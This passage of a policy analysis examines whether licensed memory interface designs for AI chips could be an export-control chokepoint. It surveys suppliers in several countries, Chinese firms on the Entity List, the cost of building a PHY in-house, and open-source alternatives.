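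Some suppliers also collect royalties. Joinsilicon charges either a percentage of the chip's average selling price or a fixed amount per chip, once the customer is producing and selling the chip. A customer that pays royalties has to tell the supplier how many chips it has sold, which an inspector would want to know. But Joinsilicon can charge a licence fee instead of royalties, so a customer that wanted to keep its sales volumes private could pay in advance.

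### Where a control could act

The supplier's work is much more important to the customer at some steps than at others.

| Step | What the supplier provides | Effect if the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of process | A PHY for that node, or a port to it | The designer needs another supplier or another process |
| Delivery | Controller code, PHY layout or outline, models, manuals | The project cannot use this design |
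| Integration | Reviews and corrected files | Delay, and a higher risk that the first chip fails |
| Tape-out | The full PHY layout, where the supplier sends it to the foundry | The foundry cannot finish the chip's layout |
| First chips | Training software and help with faults | The interface may run slowly or unreliably |
| Volume production | Occasional fixes and support for new memory chips | Little |

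Refusing a licence is most effective before the design is delivered, because the designer's copy can't be recalled afterwards. The contract may forbid reuse, but nothing technical stops a designer with the full layout from putting the same PHY into its next chip on the same process. A firm that moves to a new node every two years would soon need another licence. A Chinese firm with access to only one advanced domestic process could use the same layout for several generations of chips, so a control imposed after its first licence would have little effect until it wanted faster memory.

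Cutting off support, as US suppliers briefly did with Chinese customers in 2025, mainly hurts projects that have received a licensed design but don't yet have a working chip. It hardly affects chips already in production.

Many designers never take out a separate licence. They hire a design-service company, which designs the whole chip, including its memory interface, and often orders the wafers too. Licences brought in only 9% of Joinsilicon's revenue in 2025, while chip design brought in 42% and the supply of finished chips 49%. The company uses some of its own interface designs in that other work, so a rule that applied only to licences would miss some of the chips that contain the same circuits. Covering design services would also give the authority better information, because a company that designs a chip and orders its wafers knows what the chip is for and how many the customer wants,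 while a licensor may know neither.

The number of transactions would be manageable. Joinsilicon, with 388 employees, took on 64 new projects of all kinds in 2025. No public figure exists for the number of interface licences worldwide, but suppliers of interface designs of every kind earned about $2.5 billion in 2025. At an assumed average of $2 million per licence, that would be very roughly 1,250 licences a year, only some of them for memory.

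### The market and its largest suppliers

The $2.5 billion figure comes from the founder of IPnest, a research firm that tracks design IP, writing in SemiWiki (2026). The market was worth $250 million in 2009 and has grown by an average of about 15% a year since. It is still small compared with its largest suppliers, as Synopsys alone earned almost as much from all its businesses in a single quarter of 2026. IPnest's estimates are the usual reference for this market, although it sells its reports to companies that it ranks, and its first customers were Synopsys and Cadence.

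Interface designs also grew from 18% of design IP sales in 2017 to 25% in 2022, according to SemiWiki's *AI Booming is Fueling Interface IP 23.5% YoY Growth*. Design IP sales totaled $6.67 billion in 2022, so interface designs accounted for about $1.7 billion. If IPnest has counted the same products throughout, sales of interface designs grew by half from 2022 to 2025.

IPnest's 2025 report attributes much of the previous year's growth to suppliers of wired interfaces for high-performance computing. SemiWiki lists four of them: Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave and Rambus. Synopsys has long been the largest. All are American except Alphawave, a British company that Qualcomm, an American company, has bought.

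These figures overstate how many of the leaders sell complete memory interfaces. The wired-interface category includes PCI Express, Ethernet and links between dies as well as memory, and Alphawave built its business mainly on fast serial links between chips. Rambus no longer sells PHYs. Of the four, only Synopsys and Cadence are large suppliers of both halves of the interface for several kinds of memory. A ranking by revenue is also a poor guide to who could replace them, because a supplier with a working PHY and few customers would hardly appear in it.

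### What suppliers advertise and what they have shown

A supplier can advertise a design before making any chips with it. A test chip that works with real memory is better evidence than an advertisement, and a customer's product that ships in large numbers is better still. Volume production is hard to confirm from public sources, even for the market leaders, because chip companies seldom disclose which licensed circuits their products contain.

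Most of the evidence in Design & Reuse's HBM catalogue is of the weakest kind. The short descriptions name a supplier for 28 of the 46 entries: ten from Synopsys, four each from Rambus, GUC and Innosilicon, three from SkyeChip, two from SmartDV and one from MSquare. The 18 entries without a named supplier include PHYs for HBM3E on TSMC's 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm processes and for HBM4E at Rapidus, the new Japanese foundry. Some of the 18 are probably Cadence's, since Cadence sells HBM PHYs and the catalogue lists none under its name.

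There are also fewer independent designs than entries. The same PHY can have a separate entry for each process, and Synopsys has more than one entry for what seems to be the same HBM4 controller.

### Suppliers in the United States

Synopsys has the widest range in the catalogue. Besides the HBM4 PHYs, it advertises an HBM4E PHY for TSMC's 2 nm process, an HBM3 PHY for 7 nm and matching controllers. One of its controllers is for custom HBM4, so it could still sell a controller if part of the interface moved into the memory stack.

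Synopsys does not say in its accounts how much it earns from memory interfaces. In its results for the quarter to July, it groups them with other interfaces, logic libraries, on-chip memories and security circuits in its Design IP segment (Synopsys, 2026). The segment had returned to growth after a decline. In its forecasts for the rest of the year, the company assumes that the US government will not further change its export controls or Entity List restrictions, which suggests that new controls could noticeably reduce its sales.

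Cadence is the other large American supplier and, like Synopsys, also sells chip design software. It offers PHYs and controllers for HBM, GDDR7 and LPDDR5X. Cadence (2023) and Rambus announced on 20 July 2023 that Cadence would buy Rambus' business in memory PHYs and in SerDes, the circuits for fast serial links. In September Cadence announced that it had completed the purchase, which also brought it experienced PHY engineers in the United States, India and Canada.

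The price Cadence paid for Rambus's PHY IP business is uncertain. Converge Digest's *Cadence completes acquisition of PHY IP assets from Rambus* (2023) noted that the companies had not disclosed the financial terms, while Canadian Lawyer's *Cadence acquires Rambus PHY IP Business in strategic tech deal* put the value at $110 million. If that figure is right, Cadence paid a modest sum for one of the few established memory PHY businesses in the West, and much of what it bought was the engineers.

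Rambus kept its memory controllers, its other interface controllers and its security designs. It now advertises HBM controllers for every generation from HBM2 to HBM4E. Controls on PHY designs alone would not affect this business, and extending them to controllers would restrict a part of the interface that is easier to replace than the PHY.

The sale also shows how quickly supply can become more concentrated. Before September 2023, a customer that wanted an American PHY could choose between Synopsys, Cadence and Rambus, but afterwards only Synopsys and Cadence remained. Qualcomm's purchase of Alphawave may have a similar effect. Qualcomm designs AI accelerators, so other accelerator companies might hesitate to depend on it for a critical circuit, even if it continues to license Alphawave's designs.

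### Suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Britain and Malaysia

The Taiwanese company GUC has demonstrated a 3 nm HBM4 interface with real memory, and it also advertises HBM PHYs for older TSMC processes, including 16 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm. GUC is mainly a design-service company and has close ties to TSMC. Customers often get its interface as part of a chip that GUC has helped to design.

OPENEDGES, a South Korean company, licenses controllers and PHYs, mainly for the LPDDR family, and also has an HBM3 design. Much of its PHY engineering takes place in Canada. This complicates export controls because the relevant country could be where the company is registered, where the engineers work, or where the customer receives the files.

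The British company Alphawave has offered HBM controllers and PHYs alongside its serial links. It is now a subsidiary of Qualcomm, an American company, which makes it easier for the US government to influence, regardless of how far US rules formally apply to it.

The Malaysian company SkyeChip advertises HBM3 PHYs and controllers for TSMC's 12 nm and 7 nm processes and Samsung's 4 nm process. It also lists a combined PHY for HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E on Samsung's process. The catalogue does not show which of these designs SkyeChip has tested or which customers use them. Still, a company from outside the established chip-design countries already offers the newest generation of HBM interface. SmartDV, which has much of its engineering in India, sells HBM2 and HBM3 controllers but lists no HBM PHY.

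### Innosilicon

Innosilicon, based in Wuhan, is China's most prominent supplier of memory interfaces. Design & Reuse's *Innosilicon Technology Ltd IP Catalog* lists 151 products, including PHYs and controllers for HBM3E, GDDR7 and LPDDR5X. In its profile there, Innosilicon claims 18 years of experience, more than 1,300 employees and designs on processes from 55 nm to 3 nm. It also names Qualcomm, AMD, Microsoft and Amazon as customers, but does not give the products or dates.

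Innosilicon's list of foundries matters more for a control than its list of customers. It includes TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, UMC, Intel and SMIC, China's largest foundry. None of the 46 HBM descriptions in the catalogue mentions SMIC. An accelerator company that can no longer use foreign foundries needs a PHY for a Chinese process, and Innosilicon appears well placed to sell it one. Its profile does not specify which memories it supports at SMIC or on which nodes. SMIC has no 3 nm process, so Innosilicon's 3 nm designs must be for a foreign foundry.

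The evidence for Innosilicon's designs varies by memory type. Innosilicon describes its older HBM2E PHY as proven in silicon at up to 3.6 Gb/s per pin. It says its newest HBM product complies with the published HBM3E standard but only with the preliminary HBM4 specification, so the HBM4 part was probably still at an early stage when Innosilicon wrote the description. It also advertises a GDDR7 PHY that supports GDDR6 and GDDR6X, which suggests experience with fast graphics memory but doesn't show that the PHY works with GDDR7 chips at full speed.

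The most recent evidence concerns LPDDR. In January 2026 Innosilicon announced that it had delivered a combined LPDDR6 and LPDDR5X interface to its first customer. Campbell (2026), in *Innosilicon ships 14.4 Gbps LPDDR6 IP to its first customers*, quotes the company as mentioning one unnamed "leading customer". Mujtaba, in *Innosilicon LPDDR6/5X Memory Controller IP Delivered To First Customers*, refers to several customers and reports that Innosilicon considers the design on track for mass production, with the first products due in 2026. The interface runs at up to 14.4 Gb/s per pin with LPDDR6, compared with 9.6 Gb/s for Innosilicon's existing LPDDR5X design. It includes decision-feedback equalisation and continuous correction for voltage and temperature, two of the functions that make a modern PHY hard to build.

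Delivery in this business means that the customer has received design files. It still has to finish its chip, have a foundry make it and test the result. The announcement is good evidence that a serious Chinese customer chose a Chinese interface for the newest low-power memory, but not yet that the interface works in millions of phones. Innosilicon has described the process only as advanced FinFET, which fits some of SMIC's processes as well as those of foreign foundries.

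### Joinsilicon, VeriSilicon and MSquare

Joinsilicon, which is seeking a Hong Kong stock listing, is much smaller than Innosilicon but discloses more. Its revenue rose from RMB 75 million in 2023 to RMB 484 million (about $67 million) in 2025, and AI chips brought in 90% of it. It employed 317 research and technical staff at the end of 2025 and spent RMB 239 million on research and development that year, almost half its revenue. Its interface designs cover processes from 12 nm to 4 nm and include an HBM3 and HBM3E PHY at up to 9.6 Gb/s per pin, as well as LPDDR5X and several links between chips.

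Joinsilicon has an LPDDR5X PHY for a 4 nm process on the market. It has also delivered a 4 nm AI server chip that uses HBM3 with a bandwidth of 819.2 GB/s. That figure matches one stack with 1,024 data pins at 6.4 Gb/s each:

1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819.2 GB/s

This is two-thirds of the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack. The chip is evidence that Joinsilicon can integrate an HBM3 interface in a finished product, but the company may not have designed the PHY. It describes the chip's die-to-die links as its own but does not say the same of the HBM3 interface. It still plans to develop HBM3E, so that part of the portfolio may not be complete.

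Joinsilicon has relied on foreign designs. In 2023 it paid a Nasdaq-listed multinational group RMB 23.5 million for design IP, about twice what it earned from its own licences that year. The group sells EDA software and IP, a description that fits both Synopsys and Cadence. It was not among Joinsilicon's five largest suppliers in 2024 or 2025, when the fifth-largest received RMB 7.5 million and RMB 14.3 million respectively. Joinsilicon may have replaced the foreign designs with its own, or it may have had fewer projects that needed them.

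Some of Joinsilicon's projects still use American software, design IP and components, but its lawyers concluded that these uses did not trigger US export restrictions. The company also depends on foreign factories for its most advanced work, because no Chinese foundry offers a 4 nm process comparable to those of TSMC and Samsung. If it lost access to those factories, its 4 nm PHYs would be of little use until it had redesigned them for a domestic process. It is already developing a fast serial link for the most advanced process available in China and helping domestic foundries with their basic circuit libraries, which would be useful preparation for such a redesign.

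Joinsilicon's licensing business is small and depends on few customers. It earned RMB 43.4 million from licences in 2025, and the server company mentioned earlier accounted for about 80% of that. Its largest customer overall, a maker of AI chips for devices outside data centres, provided 37% of revenue, down from 82% the year before. Joinsilicon could therefore supply perhaps a few projects a year, and could not quickly serve every Chinese company that lost access to Synopsys or Cadence.

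VeriSilicon is a much larger Chinese design company that designs custom chips and licenses its own circuits, including signal and video processors. It is listed in Shanghai and plans a second listing in Hong Kong. Its 2025 revenue was RMB 3.15 billion (about $440 million), a third of it from outside mainland China, and its five largest customers accounted for 46% of the total. It spent RMB 1.31 billion on research and development, more than five times as much as Joinsilicon, and lost RMB 528 million.

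VeriSilicon is probably more important as a buyer of memory interface designs than as a seller. It licenses some design IP from other companies, considers part of it important to its business, and also relies on outside EDA software. It lists the loss of these licences, including through new government restrictions, as a business risk. It doesn't specify which of the licensed circuits are memory interfaces. But if a Chinese company with a research budget of that size still licenses important designs from others, many smaller ones presumably do too, so a refusal by foreign suppliers would still disrupt Chinese projects.

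MSquare, a Chinese company based in Shanghai, has one entry in the HBM catalogue, for an HBM3 interface. The description includes high throughput and low latency but no manufacturing process or customer. This is evidence only that MSquare advertises an HBM3 design.

The table compares the suppliers that sell PHYs or controllers for the three kinds of memory. It leaves out VeriSilicon, for the reason above.

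| Supplier | Based in | What it advertises | Evidence beyond advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | United States | HBM3 to HBM4E on TSMC 7 nm to 2 nm; LPDDR5X | Long record with customers, who are rarely named |
| Cadence | United States | HBM, GDDR7, LPDDR5X | Same, plus the PHY teams it bought from Rambus |
| Rambus | United States | Controllers only, HBM2 to HBM4E | Long record with customers |
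| GUC | Taiwan | HBM on TSMC 16 nm to 3 nm | HBM4 interface working with real memory |
| OPENEDGES | South Korea | LPDDR5X, HBM3 | Specialist in LPDDR |
| Alphawave | Britain, with an American parent | HBM | Specialist in serial links |
| SkyeChip | Malaysia | HBM3 to HBM4E on TSMC and Samsung processes | Catalogue entries only |
| SmartDV | India and United States | HBM2 and HBM3 controllers only | Catalogue entries only |
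| Innosilicon | China | HBM2E to HBM4, GDDR7, LPDDR5X, LPDDR6 | HBM2E in silicon by its own account; LPDDR6/5X files delivered |
| Joinsilicon | China | HBM3/3E, LPDDR5X on 12 nm to 4 nm | Finished 4 nm chip with HBM3, PHY of uncertain origin |
| MSquare | China | HBM3 | Catalogue entry only |

### Whether supply is concentrated enough to be a chokepoint

A chokepoint needs few suppliers and buyers who cannot soon replace them. Counting companies overstates the number of suppliers available to a designer, who needs a PHY designed for a particular memory and a particular process. There may be eight suppliers of HBM interfaces worldwide but only two or three with a tested design for a project's chosen node.

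The supply of HBM interface designs comes closest to a chokepoint at the newest nodes. For HBM4 on TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes, the most credible suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and GUC, all in the United States or Taiwan. If they all refused a customer, it would have to use a less proven design from another supplier or spend time building its own. But a chip designer using these processes also needs HBM stacks from one of three manufacturers and capacity at TSMC, and governments can already restrict both. A control on interface designs would therefore be least needed at these nodes, even though it would be strongest there. For HBM3 on older nodes, the suppliers include SkyeChip, Innosilicon, Joinsilicon and MSquare, so a Chinese buyer would still have several suppliers to try if American and Taiwanese companies all refused.

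GDDR7 seems to have the fewest suppliers. Nvidia and AMD, which make most of the world's graphics processors, design their own interfaces, so few outside companies had a reason to invest in one. Cadence and Innosilicon offer a PHY, and Rambus sells a controller. A refusal by Cadence could therefore matter to a company outside China that was unwilling to buy from a Chinese supplier. A Chinese company would turn to Innosilicon, and its loss would depend on whether Innosilicon's PHY reaches 32 Gb/s per pin in practice. If the PHY supported only two-level signalling, the designer would need twice as many memory chips and PHYs for the same bandwidth.

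LPDDR5X isn't a chokepoint. Phones, laptops and cars all need the interface, so many more companies supply designs for it than for HBM or GDDR7. Synopsys, Cadence, OPENEDGES, Innosilicon and Joinsilicon, spread across three jurisdictions, all sell complete designs or PHYs. As a crude indication of the difference, Design & Reuse's catalogue lists 705 entries for the wider DDR family and 46 for HBM, although many of the 705 are versions of the same design or belong to older generations. Innosilicon already has a customer for the generation after LPDDR5X, so a control that began now would probably be late.

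These conclusions assume that China is the target of the control. Under a treaty that included China, Innosilicon, Joinsilicon and MSquare would have to follow the same rules as Synopsys and Cadence. The eleven suppliers in the table operate from seven jurisdictions, few enough for an international body to ask each supplier for a list of its licences. The LPDDR5X lists would include many phone and car chips. The GDDR7 lists would be short, and a new licensee might well warrant a visit. Chip companies that design their own interfaces, as Nvidia and AMD do, would not appear on any supplier's list.

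## Whether chip designers could build the interface themselves

A chip designer that cannot license a memory interface can try to design one. The PHY is harder to design than the controller, and the first version a foundry makes often has some fault. The delay that a control could cause therefore depends mostly on how long a capable team needs to produce a PHY that works in every chip.

### What a team needs

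A PHY project needs all of the following:

- Analog and layout engineers to design the drivers, receivers, delay lines and clock generators, digital engineers for the surrounding logic, and firmware engineers for the training routine.
- EDA tools that simulate the circuits and check the layout.
- The foundry's process design kit, which contains the transistor models and layout rules for one process. Foundries normally release it only under a confidentiality agreement.
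- Samples of the memory, from more than one maker if possible.
- A test chip, with a package and a circuit board that carry fast signals cleanly.
- Oscilloscopes and other equipment fast enough to measure those signals.
- Time and money for at least one revision.

Mestice and colleagues had most of this for their 12 nm LPDDR4X PHY. The project had six authors and European Union funding. Its test chip, 3.45 mm on each side, carried two copies of the PHY. They simulated the design at temperatures from 0 to 125 °C and at supply voltages above and below the intended 0.6 V. At full speed, the data eye was 80 mV high in the worst case and 140 mV in the best, so a PHY that works on a typical chip can still fail on a slow one.

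Measuring the design's performance took as much care as creating it. The researchers removed the memory and its socket and soldered probes to the board in their place, but they still had to leave the full-speed test for later work. A commercial team with the same results would need a better board and package, and possibly a second chip, before it could offer the design to customers.

Measuring the signals of faster memory requires better equipment. A wire that alternates between high and low voltage at 4.266 Gb/s completes 2.13 billion cycles a second, and the group's oscilloscope could follow signals up to 6 GHz. GDDR7 at 21.3 billion symbols a second can complete up to 10.7 billion cycles a second, and seeing the shape of its pulses requires equipment that reaches about 30 GHz. Such instruments are expensive and often suit only one kind of interface. A Chinese designer of storage controllers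 recently budgeted RMB 110 million (about $15 million) for the analysers, oscilloscopes, servers and other hardware needed for a single chip with the next generation of PCI Express.

Samples of LPDDR5X and GDDR7 are easy to get because distributors sell the chips in large numbers. HBM samples are harder to get, and an HBM test chip also needs an interposer. Controls on HBM chips therefore also make it harder to develop an HBM PHY.

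### Time, staff and cost

Companies rarely publish what a PHY cost them, so estimates rely on indirect evidence. Joinsilicon's research spending in 2025 was about RMB 750,000 (about $105,000) for each research and technical employee. The company allows up to 540 days for a development project, but its engineers can start from circuits they already have, so a new team would need longer. A plausible schedule for a first PHY is about a year for design and layout, four months for the foundry to make a test chip, three months to measure it, and most of another year to correct the design and make and measure a second test chip.

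| | Controller | PHY |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 10–15 | 30–50 |
| Time | 12–18 months | 24–36 months |
| Engineer-years | 10–23 | 60–150 |
| Staff cost at $105,000 a year each | $1–2.4 million | $6–16 million |
| Test chips and equipment | Little | $4–15 million |
| Total | About $1–3 million | About $10–30 million |

The headcounts and the cost of test chips are assumptions, and experienced engineers in the United States would cost perhaps twice as much. The estimate also assumes the team shares its manufacturing runs with other designers. A full set of masks costs far more. The storage company mentioned above budgeted an average of RMB 170 million (about $24 million) per chip for tape-out.

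On these figures, building a PHY costs 5 to 15 times as much as a $2 million licence, but that is still a small part of an accelerator project's budget. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, planned in 2025 to spend RMB 2.9 billion (about $400 million) on a new chip platform, and a $10 to 30 million PHY would be roughly 3% to 8% of that. The delay matters more, because the memory industry can move to a new generation in the two or three years it takes to build a PHY. A team that starts from nothing when a supplier refuses it will probably finish with a PHY for an older generation of memory.

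The controller delays a project much less than the PHY does. Engineers can test most of its logic in simulation or on a programmable chip (FPGA) before tape-out, and they can work on it while colleagues design the rest of the accelerator.

### Companies that already design their own

Nvidia and Micron developed GDDR6X, a version of GDDR6 that uses four signal levels, and Nvidia released the first graphics processors with it in 2020. No other processor company adopted GDDR6X, so suppliers had little reason to sell an interface for it, and Nvidia almost certainly designed its own. AMD worked with SK Hynix on the first HBM and in 2015 shipped the first graphics processor to use it, when there was hardly a market for HBM interfaces.

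AMD also buys designs. In 2014 it agreed to license interface and other circuits from Synopsys. About 150 AMD engineers moved to Synopsys, which also received rights to some of AMD's own interface designs. AMD could build these circuits but decided it was better to buy some of them. The number of engineers is a useful indication of the scale of the work, although they worked on many kinds of circuit besides memory interfaces.

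Broadcom helps customers such as Google develop custom accelerators, and it designs and supplies the fast circuits that connect those chips to memory and to each other, so its customers need no interface licence of their own. In 2020 it announced a 5 nm custom chip with an HBM2E interface running at 3.6 Gb/s per pin.

All these companies had years of practice, large engineering teams and access to the best foundries. The Chinese designers on the US Entity List are a better test of what a company can do when it is refused a licence. Foreign organisations on that list need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology, and applications are usually refused.

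### Huawei

When the United States added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, was already one of the largest chip designers in the world. HiSilicon's Kirin 980 phone processor of 2018 used LPDDR4X memory and TSMC's 7 nm process. The Kirin 9000 followed in October 2020 on TSMC's 5 nm process and added support for LPDDR5. But such a processor takes about two years or more to develop, so Huawei may have obtained parts of the interface before the listing.

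TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020, after the United States tightened its rules. Huawei's next flagship processor, the Kirin 9000S, appeared in a phone in August 2023. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made the processor with its second-generation 7 nm process and that the phone contained LPDDR5 chips from SK Hynix.

The strongest evidence in Huawei's case is its move from TSMC to SMIC. A PHY layout for TSMC does not work at SMIC, and in 2019 SMIC did not yet offer the process it later used for the Kirin 9000S. HiSilicon or a Chinese supplier must therefore have laid out an LPDDR5 PHY for SMIC after the listing, although its engineers could have reused the digital logic and circuit structure of an older one. Teardowns identify the factory and the memory maker, but they seldom reveal who designed the PHY.

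Huawei lost time between the Kirin 9000 and the Kirin 9000S, which came out almost three years apart. Both supported LPDDR5, while rival phones had begun to use LPDDR5X by 2022. The PHY may not have caused the delay, because Huawei also had to wait for SMIC's manufacturing process and had trouble buying newer memory.

Huawei's AI accelerators are weaker evidence that it could build the interface itself. The Ascend 910 of 2019 used HBM2, and the later 910B and 910C used the faster HBM2E. In some of these later chips, TechInsights found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, along with TSMC processor dies apparently ordered through an intermediary. Huawei could have built those dies with interface layouts it already had for TSMC's process. In September 2025 it announced that its next accelerators would use HBM of its own design, which would give it control of both ends of the connection.

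### Moore Threads

Moore Threads, a Beijing company founded in 2020, designs graphics processors for games and AI. The United States added it to the Entity List in October 2023. The memory bandwidth of its processors had risen quickly before then, according to a broker's summary of the company's prospectus (Chen and Li 2025, *Electronics Industry Weekly*).

| Chip | Year | Largest memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
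|---|---|---|---|
| Sudi | 2021 | 16 GB | 136 GB/s |
| Chunxiao | 2022 | 32 GB | 448 GB/s |
| Quyuan | 2023 | 48 GB | 768 GB/s |
| Pinghu | 2024 | 80 GB | Not disclosed |

The 448 GB/s of the 2022 chip matches 256 data pins of GDDR6 at 14 Gb/s each:

256 × 14 ÷ 8 = 448 GB/s

Its successor's 768 GB/s is consistent with 384 pins at 16 Gb/s. If those are the actual designs, speed per pin rose by only 14%, and most of the extra bandwidth came from adding pins.

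Moore Threads probably did not design the interface in its first GPU. Pandaily's *Moore Threads IPO* reports that the company produced that GPU in under 300 days. A foundry needs several months to make a chip, which leaves about half a year for design, far too little for a new PHY. The company had an unusual head start in other respects, since its founder had spent 14 years at Nvidia, as vice president and head of its Chinese business, and its chief technology officer had also worked there.

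Moore Threads' Quyuan and Pinghu chips also don't clearly show whether the company could build the interface itself. It released Quyuan in September 2023, a month before the listing. Pinghu came out in 2024, so its design must have been well advanced by October 2023, and any interface licence would predate that.

Moore Threads' later work provides better evidence. Chen and Li describe a package that combines processor dies with HBM3E on an interposer and uses the company's own HBM controller, which works with both foreign and Chinese HBM. They do not identify who designed the PHY. Moore Threads has also developed a process design kit with a Chinese foundry and tested important GPU circuits in silicon there. A team building a PHY for a Chinese process would need that kind of access to the foundry.

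Being on the Entity List did restrict Moore Threads. In its *Sponsor's Letter* for the company's stock market listing, CITIC Securities (2025) warned investors that the Entity List limits the purchase or use of design IP and development tools that contain American technology. Moore Threads had already changed some suppliers, and CITIC Securities said further changes could raise the company's costs.

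The company may have kept growing for several reasons besides its engineers' skill. Its inventory rose from RMB 275 million at the end of 2023 to RMB 647 million a year later, and its advance payments to suppliers rose from RMB 76 million at the end of 2023 to RMB 1.13 billion in June 2025. Stocks of memory and finished chips can sustain sales for a while, but they do not supply an interface for the next manufacturing process.

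Moore Threads also had plenty of money. By November 2024 it had raised more than RMB 5 billion from investors including ByteDance, Tencent and the state-owned China Mobile, according to TechNode's *Chinese GPU unicorn Moore Threads files for IPO in China* (2024). It spent RMB 1.36 billion on research and development in 2024, about three times its revenue. Even a PHY at the top of the estimated range would have cost it about RMB 70 million a year for three years, or around 5% of its 2024 R&D spending each year.

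Sales have continued to rise despite the listing. Moore Threads (2026) reported revenue of RMB 738 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 155% on a year earlier, and a small net profit, although it would have made a loss without one-off gains. Revenue is weak evidence of the quality of its memory interface, however, because Chinese customers who cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips may accept slower ones.

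### Biren and Cambricon

The United States listed Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI accelerators, at the same time as Moore Threads. Biren unveiled its first processor, the BR100, in August 2022, according to Pandaily's *Biren Technology Secures CSRC Filing for Hong Kong IPO*. Caixin Global's *Cash-Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025) reports that Biren still sells three AI chips it launched between 2023 and 2025. Its revenue rose from RMB 500,000 in 2022 to RMB 337 million in 2024, but it spent more than six times its revenue on research over three years.

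Biren's three products in three years are limited evidence of a recovery, because companies often develop several chips from one design and Biren could have reused an interface it already had. Its next chip, the BR20X, is a more useful test because Biren expected to start selling it in 2026, about three years after the listing, which is just long enough to develop a new PHY on the estimate above. The company has money for such a project. Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026) reported that it raised $717 million when its shares began trading. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* reported that Biren has also turned to Chinese suppliers, so it may not need to design a PHY.

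Cambricon has been on the Entity List since December 2022, and its spending plans suggest that listed companies still buy a good deal of design IP and EDA. It set aside RMB 401 million (about $56 million) for these, around 14% of its RMB 2.9 billion chip platform budget. Not all of that is for memory interfaces, but Cambricon evidently expected suppliers to sell to it.

None of these cases isolates the effect of losing interface designs. The Entity List cut the companies off from foundries, software and components at the same time, and losing a foundry usually does more damage than losing a PHY. The cases suggest that a well-funded Chinese company can obtain a working interface within about three years, but they do not separate the companies that designed one from those that bought one from Innosilicon or another Chinese supplier.

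### When a slower PHY is good enough

A home-made PHY does not have to match a licensed one. If it reaches 70% of the speed, the designer can make up the difference with more data pins:

1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43, or 43% more pins

An LPDDR5X interface would then run at about 6 Gb/s per pin instead of 8.533 and deliver 48 GB/s instead of 68. An HBM3E stack would deliver 860 GB/s instead of 1,229. To make up the lost bandwidth, the designer has to add whole interfaces or stacks, and each takes up some of the 66 mm of chip edge available for memory. The table again uses Wu and colleagues' widths of 4.1 mm for LPDDR5X and 11 mm for HBM3E.

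| Design with licensed PHYs | Total bandwidth | Edge used | Number needed at 70% speed | Edge needed | Fits in 66 mm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 LPDDR5X interfaces | 546 GB/s | 33 mm | 12 | 49 mm | Yes |
| 16 LPDDR5X interfaces | 1,092 GB/s | 66 mm | 23 | 94 mm | No |
| 4 HBM3E stacks | 4,915 GB/s | 44 mm | 6 | 66 mm | Only just |
| 6 HBM3E stacks | 7,373 GB/s | 66 mm | 9 | 99 mm | No |

A modest accelerator with a slower PHY therefore uses more chip edge but loses no bandwidth. With LPDDR5X, a designer could make up the whole difference by adding interfaces on any chip that needs less than about 760 GB/s, the most that sixteen slower interfaces can deliver. A chip that already fills its edge with licensed PHYs would lose the full 30% of its bandwidth.

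A slower home-made PHY would add little power. By Wu and colleagues' figures, reading from LPDDR5X takes about 5 pJ per bit, or 22 watts at 546 GB/s. Assuming the licensed PHY uses 2 pJ of that, close to the estimate for Mestice and colleagues' chip, a home-made PHY that used as much power at 70% speed as the licensed one does at full speed would use 43% more energy per bit, adding about 4 watts. The four additional memory packages would also draw some power when idle. With 16 GB packages, the accelerator would have 192 GB of memory instead of 128 GB, a real advantage for large models.

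The example assumes that the home-made PHY is as narrow as a commercial one, but a first attempt may be wider. Mestice and colleagues' PHY has widely spaced contacts and takes up 3.4 mm of edge for 32 data pins. A 64-pin interface with the same layout would need about 6.8 mm, so only nine would fit along the edge. At 6 Gb/s per pin, they would deliver about 430 GB/s. A team that wants to add pins therefore needs tighter packaging as well as a working circuit, or it can move the interfaces to separate dies to gain more edge.

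A designer whose slower PHY requires six HBM stacks instead of four has to obtain 50% more of a memory that governments already restrict. Controls on HBM chips and on HBM interfaces would therefore reinforce each other, whereas a designer using LPDDR5X can make up for a slower PHY by buying more memory.

### Designs that anyone can download

The most complete published PHY comes from Wavious, a chip start-up that released its design under a permissive open-source licence in 2021. The *WDDR PHY* supports LPDDR4X at 4.266 Gb/s per pin and LPDDR5 at 6.4 Gb/s, 75% of the speed of the LPDDR5X interfaces in the example above. It has a DFI connection for the controller, circuits that adjust the delay of each pin, a clock generator and a small processor that runs the calibration. Wavious had put the PHY on a test chip, according to AB Open's *Wavious releases a RISC-V LPDDR4x/5 PHY as an Apache-licensed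 open source project*.

A new team would still have most of the hard work to do. Wavious published the hardware in SystemVerilog, a language that describes circuits as code, so the team would have to draw the analog layout for its own process. Running the full set of tests requires commercial verification software from Cadence. Without it, the team could run only two basic tests, one that starts the small processor and one that sends data through the PHY and back without any memory attached.

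Wavious' *wav-lpddr-sw* explains that the software Wavious released has a place for the training routine but does not include one. Users who need one have to write it or ask Wavious for support. This is a serious gap because no PHY works reliably without training. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to the hardware code to July 2021. A competent team could use the design as a guide and perhaps save several months of digital work, but it would still need analog engineers, a process design kit and at least one test chip.

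Published controllers make this easier still. LiteDRAM, an open memory controller, has run on FPGAs for years. AB Open's *Antmicro adds an LPDDR4 PHY to Enjoy Digital's LiteDRAM, releases test board* describes how Antmicro, an engineering company, added the PHY to the project and tested it on an FPGA board. In that design, the FPGA's built-in circuits convert the data to a fast serial signal, so the published code doesn't contain the part that an accelerator designer would find hardest. Songara and colleagues have published code for another controller. A designer that lost access to commercial controllers could start from either, then spend most of its effort on speed and on checking for errors.

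### AI agents that design circuits

AI may lower the barrier faster than open-source projects have. Engineers already use language models to write the kind of hardware code used in controllers, and researchers have begun to apply them to analog design. Much of the earlier analog work covers a single step. *AutoSizer* (2026), for example, uses AI agents to choose transistor sizes, while other systems draw circuit diagrams or choose a circuit's basic structure.

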